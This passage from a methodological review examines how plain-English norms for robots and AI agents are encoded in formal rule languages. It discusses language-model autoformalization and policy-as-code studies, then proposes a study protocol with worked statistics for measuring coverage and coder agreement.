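An error in translating a rule back into English can also hide an error in the encoding. The dressing robot's rule about falls, as printed, stops applying in an emergency. A model translating it back may well write that the robot must call for support in an emergency, because that is plainly the rule's purpose. The English would then match the intended norm even though the robot's software followed a different one.

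In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used the same three steps but closed some of these loopholes. They took 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and fixed a vocabulary for each area beforehand, so the models (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) could not invent a name or paste in a phrase. A logic solver then checked whether the first and second encodings were equivalent, a much stricter test than a similarity score. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the area of law.

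Automatic repairs raised the pass rate to between 79% and 95%. But some repairs change only the English back-translation or the second encoding and leave the first encoding, which is the rule people would use, unchanged. Part of the rise therefore comes from improvements to the check alone.

Passing doesn't guarantee that an encoding is faithful to the rule either. If the first encoding drops a condition, the English made from it and the second encoding will lack it too, so the two encodings can still match. Amrollahi and colleagues had another model compare the original rules with their back-translations. When the two encodings were equivalent, it judged about 16% of the back-translations to be unrelated to the original rule or to contradict it, compared with 29% when they weren't. Such models are unreliable on legal text, however.

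Twenty-six rules still failed after every method of repair. Some needed a term that the vocabulary lacked, a gap that would have stayed hidden if the models had been free to invent names. Others had nested "and" and "or", or numerical limits that depended on something else. Exceptions were also a problem, because the back-translation tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the second encoding then reversed its meaning.

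Back-translation can also catch fewer errors when the back-translator has seen the original requirement. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested this on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, taken from programming and mathematics. Some of the statements were deliberately faulty, and others had been reworded without a change of meaning. One model described each statement in English, and a second compared the description with the requirement. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of faulty statements that the second caught was 6 to 9 percentage points lower, presumably because the description echoed the requirement.

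With the first model kept blind, the method caught 88% of the faulty statements in the formal language Lean and 94% in Dafny, another formal language. It wrongly rejected about 13% of the good statements in Lean and 8% in Dafny. The strongest judge Amster and colleagues tried did almost as well when it saw the requirement and the formal statement together, so back-translation may matter less as models improve.

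### Language models and SLEEC rules

In the two main studies of language models with SLEEC, experts still wrote the rules.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose the relations between names in the nine SLEEC rule sets. They first had to extend SLEEC, which had no way to state such relations. They asked the model for a reason before each verdict, dropped its confidence scores because they seemed arbitrary, and filtered out suggestions that contradicted each other. The results were uneven. The model suggested nothing for the dressing robot, which had more events and measures than any of the other eight systems.

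Experts still had to accept or reject every suggestion. When an accepted relation exposed a conflict between rules, they also had to decide which rule should give way.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* gives the model a larger role, having it explain in English how two rules clash and propose two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each tried to fix four faults in a rule set within 25 minutes. They did this first with the model's help, then without it on a different system.

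| System | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 4 of 4 in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |
| Forest drone | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |

The experts liked the explanations, though some of the suggested rules had syntax errors. The trial counted repaired faults but didn't check whether the repaired rules still required what the experts wanted. That check matters more when a model supplies the repairs, because a tired expert can accept the first one that satisfies the checker. In the home-care robot's rules, the shortened ban on calling for help was a repair of that sort.

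### Written policies for AI agents

Companies and programmers now write many rules for AI agents in plain English, usually without a formal language in mind, so the rules are useful test material, much like statutes. Several studies from 2026 examine how many of these rules software could check.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. They found that 85% had no verifiable requirements, either because they stated no policy or because they gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They then went through three policies sentence by sentence, set aside sentences that weren't requirements on the agent's behaviour, and judged by hand whether ordinary program code could enforce the rest.

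| Policy | Candidate requirements | Kept | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 120 | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 |

The headline figure of 74% is 93 of the 126 candidates left after exclusions. The share falls to 41% if all the candidates are counted. The result depends on the exclusions, though most seem fair, since a sentence like "the profile contains the user's email" isn't a rule. Language models produced the medical policy, which has the lowest share, because the benchmark had no safety policy of its own.

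The 74% also measures something other than expressivity. One requirement that Hong and colleagues class as unenforceable is that an airline agent ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Many rule languages can state that order easily, but code that checks the agent's use of tools can't enforce it because the code has no access to what the agent says in conversation.

Hong and colleagues also show how easily one could inflate the share of rules counted as enforceable. Applying "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" requires judgement about what counts as asking. Code could instead block compensation until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is checkable, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back, please". They mention this rewording as an option and rightly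 don't count the original as enforceable.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their coding agents. A language model split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of these statements, 1,361 were rules for the agent's behaviour:

- 17% concerned only reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it.
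- 38% required software to inspect the contents of a file.
- 29% concerned a single action, such as never pushing code to the main branch.
- 16% depended on several events, such as running the tests before committing a change.

The last two groups contain the 607 rules that the researchers' own system can enforce. A GPT-5.5 agent turned all 607 into valid code for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. This perfect score covers only 45% of the rules, which were selected because the system could handle them.

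Most of the rules that software could observe were also incomplete as written, since only 26% named every command and file they referred to. Another 64% relied on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and the rest relied on the current task. The agent can look up a test command in the project's files, so here a model can do some of the grounding as well as the encoding, though it would be much harder for it to look up what "distressed" means for a particular patient.

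Valid code sometimes encoded a rule incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues had another model translate 38 of the rules, then tested the translations on 114 recorded runs in which an agent broke one of those rules. The encoded rules caught 77% of the violations. Some were too narrow, and one round of corrections raised the share to 95%.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, an access-control language. They report that their rules cover more of the policy than the ones Hong and colleagues wrote by hand, but they don't say what share of it either set covers. Their evidence is that their rules block more of the agent's runs. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but a policy that banned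 every change would block at least as many.

Much of the policy's content also ends up outside Cedar. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. The Cedar rule checks one true-or-false value, `pending_write_confirmed`, and separate code decides what counts as restating and confirming. Four of the policy's eight sections, on matters such as how the agent presents itself, have no Cedar rules.

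*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring the English policy and the formal one to produce the same decisions in every situation. Nobody can check this directly, because the English is ambiguous. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues instead compared decisions on recorded cases. They had a model translate an airline's customer-service policy five times into Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases. The model revised each translation until the translation agreed with a judge on every recorded decision. The judge ran on the same underlying model.

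All five translations passed the check against the recorded cases. On new tasks, agents succeeded in 67% to 100% of trials under these translations and in 100% under a hand-written version. In seven of the eight failures, the rules wrongly blocked a cancellation. Under the airline's policy, a customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the claim rests on travel insurance, but some translations required an accepted reason from everyone. The recorded cases included three cancellations, all of which the judge had marked as violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would also have passed.

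## How should an expressivity study be designed and scored?

A convincing test of expressivity has to collect people's wishes before showing them a rule language, as the smart-home surveys did, and then ask them what they think of the result, as the SLEEC study did with experts. Both steps have to involve the same people and the same rules. Designers of small languages rarely come close to this.

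### How designers test their languages

SLEEC is a domain-specific language, meaning one made for a particular kind of task. In *Do Software Languages Engineers Evaluate their Languages?*, Gabriel, Goulão and Amaral (2011) examined 36 papers from 2001 to 2008, most of which presented a new domain-specific language. Only five made clear what kind of evaluation the designers had done. Ten reported no evaluation, and the other 21 gave examples, nearly all toy ones, without making clear whether anyone had done any testing. Gabriel and colleagues also warn that the experts who help develop a language may not be its eventual users, so their approval can be misleading.

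A later review, *120 Domain-Specific Languages for Security* (2024), suggests that little has changed. It found no empirical evaluation for 44 of its 120 languages. Seven had a user study, and one had a systematic comparison with other languages. The designers of nine assessed expressiveness, but only by considering what the syntax allows. Challenger, Kardas and Tekinerdogan (2016), in *A systematic approach to evaluating domain-specific modeling language environments for multi-agent systems*, make a similar complaint about languages for designing groups of software agents.

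Kahraman and Bilgen (2015), in *A framework for qualitative assessment of domain-specific languages*, propose that evaluators first choose a point of view and then rate the qualities that matter from it. Kahraman (2013), in *A Framework for Qualitative Assessment of Domain Specific Languages*, the thesis behind the article, lists ten qualities and divides them into 26 smaller ones. The list distinguishes "completeness", which means that the language can express every concept and scenario in its domain, from "expressiveness", which means that people can easily turn the solution they have in mind into a program. Coverage is closer to completeness. But the framework relies on ratings, and an expert who rates completeness without a list of wanted rules can give only an impression.

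Things are no better in law. Novotná and Libal, in *An Evaluation of Methodologies for Legal Formalization*, reviewed recent attempts to turn legislation into logic and knew of only two that legal experts had evaluated. In one, the researchers put formulas for part of the EU's data protection law into readable form, and four lawyers answered yes-or-no questions about them. In the other, 18 law students commented on code in Catala, and the researchers sorted the comments into positive, negative and mixed. One question was whether the students could read the code without getting a headache. Novotná and Libal would like more neutral questions, evaluators from outside the research team, and a measure of how far the evaluators agree.

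### Two tests on vehicle requirements

The best model for a study of norms is a study of automotive requirements by Post, Menzel and Podelski. *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements* tested a set of English sentence patterns that software can translate into temporal logic. The patterns add clock time to templates by Dwyer and colleagues. The researchers took 289 statements from five projects at Bosch and removed 44 that were headings, duplicates or not requirements on behaviour, after discussing every deletion with two other experts. A requirements engineer then tried to restate each of the remaining 245 in the patterns without changing its meaning.

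The engineer could not restate 39 of them. Of these, 25 needed a way to say that something must remain possible, such as starting the engine when the car is in park. Another eight were too vague for anyone to understand, five described what the product should look like, and one was about matters outside the system. Sorting failures this way is useful because only the first group reveals a gap in the patterns.

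Post and colleagues then added three patterns for possibility, which reduced the 39 failures to 14 and raised the share of requirements without a problem from 84% to 94%. However, they based the new patterns on these same requirements, so the higher figure needs confirming on requirements not used to improve the language.

In *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain*, Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas repeated the exercise with 100 requirements from the truck maker Scania, without removing any first. They could express about 70. Another 24 described data rather than behaviour, and they could not express the remaining six. They therefore report two figures, 70% of all the requirements and 92% of those about behaviour.

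Filipovikj and colleagues also found requirements that fitted two patterns with different meanings. For example, if the parking brake's status is "error" or "not available", the system shall use the value "not set". Under one pattern, the system must switch to that value eventually, after any delay. Under the other, it must keep the value for ever, even after the fault has gone. They counted a requirement as a success if some pattern matched the meaning as they understood it, though they consulted the engineers about the most ambiguous ones.

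*Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* objects that formal-methods experts did the encoding in such studies, so the results don't show what the intended users can do. That seems a little harsh on the Bosch study, where a requirements engineer did the encoding, but the people who wrote the requirements didn't do the encoding or the judging in either study.

### A protocol for norms

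The protocol below combines these methods with some new steps. "New" marks a proposal that nobody seems to have tried with a norm language.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Recruit experts who had no part in designing the language | Novotná and Libal recommend it |
| 2. Collect rules in plain words before showing the language | The smart-home surveys |
| 3. Record what each author wants in particular situations | New |
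| 4. Remove what is not a norm, and publish the exclusions | Post and colleagues |
| 5. Have the author and a fluent encoder encode each rule separately | New |
| 6. Add a few rules known to be inexpressible | New |
| 7. Have someone else translate the encodings back into English | Novotná and Libal ask for readable translations; tests of language models add the blind translator |
| 8. Let each rule's author judge the result | New |
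| 9. Encode the same rules in a second language | Adapted from Challenger and colleagues |

The experts who supply the rules should come from every profession the language is for, with several from each, because lawyers and psychologists may want different constructs. An interviewer describes the system and a scenario, and writes down the rule in the expert's own words. Suppose a lawyer says that when a visitor asks a care robot where the medicine is, the robot must not tell the visitor and must let the user know that the visitor asked. The interviewer then asks about awkward cases, such as whether the rule applies to the district nurse and whether the robot may tell the visitor an hour later. The lawyer might answer no to both.

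Encoders and judges can compare the encoding with these fixed answers, as they would with the published wording of a statute. The interviewer should also record where the lawyer has no view, because an encoding can't contradict a view that nobody held. The interviewer also starts a dictionary that defines each term, which Post and colleagues suggest because encoders otherwise invent names without defining them.

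**Encoding.** The lawyer gets some training in the language and encodes the rule. A fluent encoder who did not help design the language works independently, using the same plain wording, recorded answers and dictionary. Either may answer that the rule cannot be encoded, and both must note every change they make. It is fair to let the designers try rules that no one else could encode, since they may know a trick, as long as the lawyer judges their encodings.

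The encoders also receive a few rules that the language cannot express, mixed in with the real ones. For SLEEC, one such rule could be "the robot must not film the user until they consent." If an encoder turns this into a 30-day ban and reports no difficulty, they have probably approximated other rules without saying so. The coverage figures should exclude these planted rules.

The person translating the code back into English sees the code and the dictionary but not the original rule. A mechanical translation is not enough. The 62 participants in the *STL* experiment judged specifications correctly only 45% of the time, and replacing the symbols with English text made no significant difference.

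Human translators make mistakes too. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate temporal logic into English, between 15% and 24% of the answers were wrong, depending on the group. The researchers should therefore also work out, with software where possible, what the encoded rule requires in each situation the lawyer considered. An encoding that lets the robot answer the visitor after an hour fails this check, even if its translation sounds correct.

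The same participants tended to say that a specification was valid whether it was or not. Authors may be equally generous about their own rules, especially at the end of a long session. Researchers can measure this by altering a few correct translations, for instance by dropping an exception, and seeing whether the authors object. They should tell the authors beforehand that some translations are deliberately wrong, and show them the correct versions afterwards.

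Challenger and colleagues had one group of developers build four systems with the language under study and another group build them without it. For comparing the expressivity of two languages, encoding the same rules in both is better, because differences between groups then can't affect the result. The only informative rules are those that one language can express and the other can't. If there are ten such rules, and the second language handles eight of them and the first handles two, the second looks better, though two equally good languages would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

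### Four outcomes and two coverage figures

| Outcome | How to recognise it | The lawyer's rule about medicine |
|---|---|---|
| *M*: encoded as meant | The author approves, and the encoding agrees with every recorded answer | The robot never tells the visitor and always tells the user |
| *A*: encoded after an accepted change | The author accepts a difference but would undo it if the language allowed | The ban ends after a day, and the lawyer puts up with that |
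| *D*: encoded with a different meaning | The encoder thought that the rule was right, but the author or a recorded answer contradicts it | The ban ends after ten minutes, and the encoder saw no problem |
| *X*: not encodable | The encoder gives up, or the author rejects every version | The lawyer will not accept any time limit |

When the author would keep a change even if the language could express the original, the rule belongs in *M*, with a note of the old wording. Each plain-language rule counts once, even if it takes three rules in the formal language.

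Let *N* = *M* + *A* + *D* + *X*, using each letter for the number of rules with that outcome. Then:

- Strict coverage = *M* / *N*
- Lenient coverage = (*M* + *A*) / *N*

Suppose 12 experts each supply five rules and encode them. Of the 60 rules, 33 are encoded as meant, 12 are encoded after an accepted change, six are encoded with a different meaning, and nine cannot be encoded. Strict coverage is 33/60, or 55%, and lenient coverage is 45/60, or 75%. Counting every rule with a valid encoding would give 51/60, or 85%.

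The altered translations make it possible to correct for errors that the experts miss. If each expert judges two of them and the group catches 18 of the 24, the experts miss about a quarter of the errors. They found six wrong encodings, so there were probably about eight in all, including two among the 45 that they approved. Subtracting those two lowers lenient coverage to about 72%.

### Why a rule failed

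Anything other than *M* needs a cause. Asking the following questions in order keeps the causes apart:

1. Can two readers agree on what the plain rule requires, with the author's help if necessary? If not, the rule is unclear.
2. Can an observer tell when each name applies, as in the test for imagined capabilities? If not, the rule has an ungrounded name.
3. Did the fluent encoder manage to write the rule as meant? If so, the author had difficulty with the syntax.
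4. If none of these applies, the language lacks a construct, and the coder should name it.

A rule that is unclear or has an ungrounded name counts as not encodable, however tidy the code looks, because nobody has said exactly what to encode. In the invented data, the causes might be:

| Outcome | Missing construct | Ungrounded name | Difficulty with the syntax | Unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
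| Accepted change | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different meaning | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not encodable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The fluent encoder encoded the five rules in the syntax column correctly, so using that person's encodings gives higher coverage. One can also argue for excluding the seven rules that were unclear or had an ungrounded name, since they don't test what the language can express.

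| Encodings and rules counted | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' own, all 60 rules | 55% | 75% |
| The fluent encoder's, all 60 rules | 63% | 82% |
| The fluent encoder's, 53 clear and grounded rules | 72% | 92% |

All six figures are correct, and a designer could report any of them in an abstract. The first row shows what experts can do with the language today, while the last row comes closest to showing what the language itself can express. Designers should choose the main figure before collecting any rules, and should publish the whole table.

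### How far to trust a perfect score

Suppose, generously, that all 27 of the experts' rules in the SLEEC study counted as successes. This does not show that SLEEC can express every rule that experts want, because rules that it can't express might simply not have come up. If the true failure rate is *p* and the rules are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* rules is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

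*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 27, the upper bound is about 10.5%, so the data would be compatible with SLEEC failing on one rule in ten. With *k* failures, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%.

But the 27 rules were not independent, because only five people wrote them. An expert who thinks in simple triggers and responses will probably write several rules that fit the grammar easily, and one who cares about lasting bans may run into the same gap in the grammar every time. The experts also held joint sessions and wrote near-identical rules, which makes the rules even less independent.

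Failures cluster in practice. In the Bosch study, 25 of the 39 requirements that the original patterns could not express came from one of the five projects, a powertrain controller in early development. Leaving out that project would have made the patterns look much better.

A standard correction replaces *n* with a smaller effective number of rules. If each expert writes *m* rules on average, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of one expert's rules are (0 for no more alike than other people's, 1 for identical), then:

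effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

In the SLEEC study, *m* is 27/5, or 5.4.

| ρ | Effective number of rules | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 14.8% |
| 0.3 | 11.6 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 45.1% |

Researchers can't tell which row is right from a study without failures, because every expert's outcomes are the same. They have to take ρ from other studies or report a range. The calculation also treats the experts as a random sample of the people who might use the language, but volunteers seldom are.

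The correction also widens the interval for imperfect scores. In the invented data, lenient coverage of 45 out of 60 has a 95% interval of about 63% to 84% if the rules are independent, and about 56% to 87% with five rules from each expert and ρ at 0.3.

The same formula helps with planning. To bring the upper bound below 5%, a study needs 59 independent rules without a failure. With ρ at 0.3, the requirement depends on how many rules each expert contributes:

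| Rules per expert | Experts needed | Total rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 38 | 76 |
| 5 | 26 | 130 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |

A study that asks each expert for ten rules instead of five needs four fewer experts, but someone has to encode, translate and judge 90 more rules. About five rules per expert seems a sensible compromise.

### Whether two coders agree

Two people who label the causes of failure will sometimes disagree, and they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for luck. If *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then:

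κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the 27 invented rules that were not encoded as meant, suppose that the labels compare as follows, with the first coder's in the rows and the second coder's in the columns:

| | Missing construct | Ungrounded name | Syntax | Unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing construct | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
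| Ungrounded name | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Syntax | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The coders agree on 22 of the 27, so *pₒ* is 0.81. Multiplying each row total by the matching column total, adding the results and dividing by 27² gives *pₑ*:

(15 × 15 + 4 × 5 + 5 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 729 = 0.38

Kappa is therefore about 0.70, which is decent but leaves room for clearer definitions.

Raw percent agreement can mislead badly when failures are rare. Suppose two coders each mark three of 60 rules as failures but never pick the same rule. They agree on 54 rules, or 90%, but these are all rules that neither coder marked as a failure, and kappa is about −0.05.

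Post and colleagues had a second person with little experience in the field code 30 of their requirements, and got a kappa of 0.86. The two coders disagreed on a requirement to use the voltage reported by the car's data network when the local measurement is not available. The newcomer encoded it as written, but the experienced engineer added that it applies only when an error arises and the network is working, which the text doesn't mention. Similarly, an encoder of norms who is also a nurse could add an exception that the lawyer never stated. Comparing both encodings with the author's recorded answers should expose such additions.

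Greenman and colleagues show how much work good agreement between labellers takes. Two of them labelled formulas separately over eight rounds and met after each round to improve their definitions. In a final test on 28 formulas, they reached a kappa of 0.91. They also had a label for answers that were correct under a different but reasonable reading of the question. A study of norms needs a similar label, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether "the user is alone" allows for a sleeping baby.

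### Constructs that nobody has asked for yet

A study can list the missing constructs it found and estimate roughly how many remain undiscovered. One method is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for unseen species. If *f₁* is the number of missing constructs that exactly one of *n* rules needed, the chance that the next rule needs a construct not yet on the list is about *f₁* / *n*. The estimate uses constructs found only once because they suggest that others have not been found yet.

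Suppose that the 15 invented rules in the first column of the table of causes each needed one missing construct:

| Missing construct | Rules | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in a response | 6 | 5 |
| A ban that ends with an event | 4 | 3 |
| Variables | 2 | 1 |
| Priority across rules | 1 | 1 |
| Explicit permission | 1 | 1 |
| An event that carries a value | 1 | 1 |

Three constructs occur once, so the estimate is 3/60, or 5%. About one new rule in 20 would reveal another gap. The estimate is rough, since one more rule about permission would have lowered it to 3.3%.

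Clustering is a problem here too, because both rules that needed variables came from the same person. One can count experts instead of rules. Four constructs each came from only one of the 12 experts, so the next expert should add about a third (4/12) of a new construct on average. A designer might reasonably interview a few more people before settling the grammar. The SLEEC article doesn't give the counts needed for either figure.

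### A version that takes less time

Lawyers and doctors may not have time to take part in such a study. Novotná and Libal, who favour expert evaluation, accept that it is usually the most time-consuming kind. If each expert spends an hour giving five rules, two hours learning the language and encoding the rules, and an hour judging the results, a study with 12 experts will take 48 hours of their time, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

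Most of the savings come from asking experts to do only what nobody else can do, which is to say what they want and whether they got it:

- Look for gaps in statutes, published requirements and surveys first, so that no expert spends an hour rediscovering that a response can't contain "and".
- Interview six experts for an hour each and collect five rules from each of them.
- Leave the encoding to one fluent person. This gives up the measure of difficulty with the syntax, but it saves the experts two hours each.
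- Ask each author to spend half an hour on the encodings that involved a change or contradicted a recorded answer, plus one other chosen at random and one deliberately wrong translation.
- Try only the failed rules in the second language. This shows whether another language fills the gaps, but not what it would lose elsewhere.

Greenman and colleagues similarly limited the work for participants and coders. They asked each researcher only nine questions, drawn at random from a larger pool, and just two of these involved writing formulas, the most demanding task. Once their two coders agreed closely, one labelled the remaining formulas and the other spot-checked the labels.

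The smaller study takes nine hours of experts' time and produces 30 rules. If one rule in ten needs some missing construct, 30 independent rules have a 96% chance of including at least one that needs it. With ρ at 0.3, the chance is still about three in four, so the study is worthwhile for a designer who wants to know what to add next. It gives much weaker support for a claim that the language is expressive enough, because even if all 30 rules succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 20% after correcting for clustering.
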